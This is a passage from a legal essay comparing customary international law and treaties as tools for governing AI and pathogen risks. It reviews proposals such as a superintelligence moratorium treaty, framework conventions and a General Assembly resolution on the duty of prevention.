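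A vague standard might also give a government good reason to want precise terms, because a rival may otherwise interpret the standard for itself and enforce it by countermeasures. It would be hard to prove that this concern has led to any negotiation on AI or pathogens so far.

In its 1996 opinion, the Court also held unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. Thirty years later no such talks are under way, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The opinion did not lead to negotiations, but there is no sign that it prevented them.

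Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, saw the duty and negotiation as compatible. In a 1983 report that Pemmaraju quotes, he observed that governments usually settle such disputes by bargaining and set aside the question of what custom requires. But he thought that all of state practice supported a duty to contain a danger arising on one's territory, "if possible, on terms agreed with other States affected". On that view, custom gives the neighbours a reason to demand talks, where the states involved settle what the host must do.

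### Proposals for AI

At least two lawyers who have long argued that existing law applies to new technology still see an urgent need for new rules on AI. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group whose statements on how existing law governs cyber operations each drew more than 100 signatures, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Beatrice Walton argued in "Duties Owed", a 2017 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, that the law on transboundary harm could help hold states accountable for minor cyberattacks.

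Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* combines the two approaches more explicitly. It recommends building AI agent governance on existing law, including a duty of care that international law "arguably" imposes. It also mentions a call by more than 300 experts for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, which governments had not done by early December. The article acknowledges that state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

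*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures that no court could order. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building AI far more capable than people.

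Under the customary duty of due diligence, a government may license a risky training run once it has assessed the danger and required reasonable precautions. This agreement would require the government to forbid the run, however careful the company was.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a broad framework convention with specific obligations only where states already agree. It would be easier to sign but would do less at first. A proposal published on Völkerrechtsblog would create a treaty-based organisation, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The proposal builds on China's 2025 initiative. All these plans depend on checking what companies do, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development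 in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

None of the proposals solves the problem of states that refuse to join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. The treaty would not bind those countries. Its parties could refuse to sell them chips, but could take countermeasures only against a country that had breached an international obligation. If that country had signed no relevant treaty, the obligation would have to come from customary law. The most ambitious of the proposed treaties would therefore need something like the customary duty to deal with the states it is most important to reach.

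### What each route can do

The choice between treaties and courts is not exclusive, and for most tasks one of them is plainly better.

| Task | Custom, as courts apply it | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Bind a state that refuses to join | Yes, if the custom exists | No |
| Ban an activity or set a numerical limit | Rarely | Yes |
| Inspect laboratories or data centres | No standing inspectors | Yes, if the parties agree |
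| Pay for precautions in poor countries | No | Yes, through a fund |
| Keep up with new science | Yes, through the standard of care | Only if amendment is easy |
| Hold a government that changes its mind | Yes | Usually only until it withdraws |
| Judge a government that did nothing at all | Yes, if a court has jurisdiction | Yes, if the treaty covers the danger |

For pathogens and AI, most of the measures that would reduce the danger require treaties. Critics are right that lawyers cannot derive inspections, limits on AI training or a compensation fund from the Corfu Channel judgment. But they are wrong to conclude that the development of customary law should wait until governments have negotiated these measures, which could take a decade or more, judging by the Pandemic Agreement and the weapons talks. In the meantime, a basic duty of care, where states have accepted one, at least makes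 it unlawful for a government to ignore a known danger.

States could clarify how far that duty extends without negotiating a full convention. The General Assembly is due to take up the Prevention Articles again in the session that opens in September 2027, when it will also receive the Secretary-General's report on complying with the climate opinion. A short resolution confirming that the duty of prevention covers harm to people from escaped pathogens or AI systems would not be binding by itself, but it would give the Court the evidence of *opinio juris* that is now missing, especially if the states with the laboratories and data centres voted for it. If those states voted against it, advocates could no longer say that they already accept the duty.
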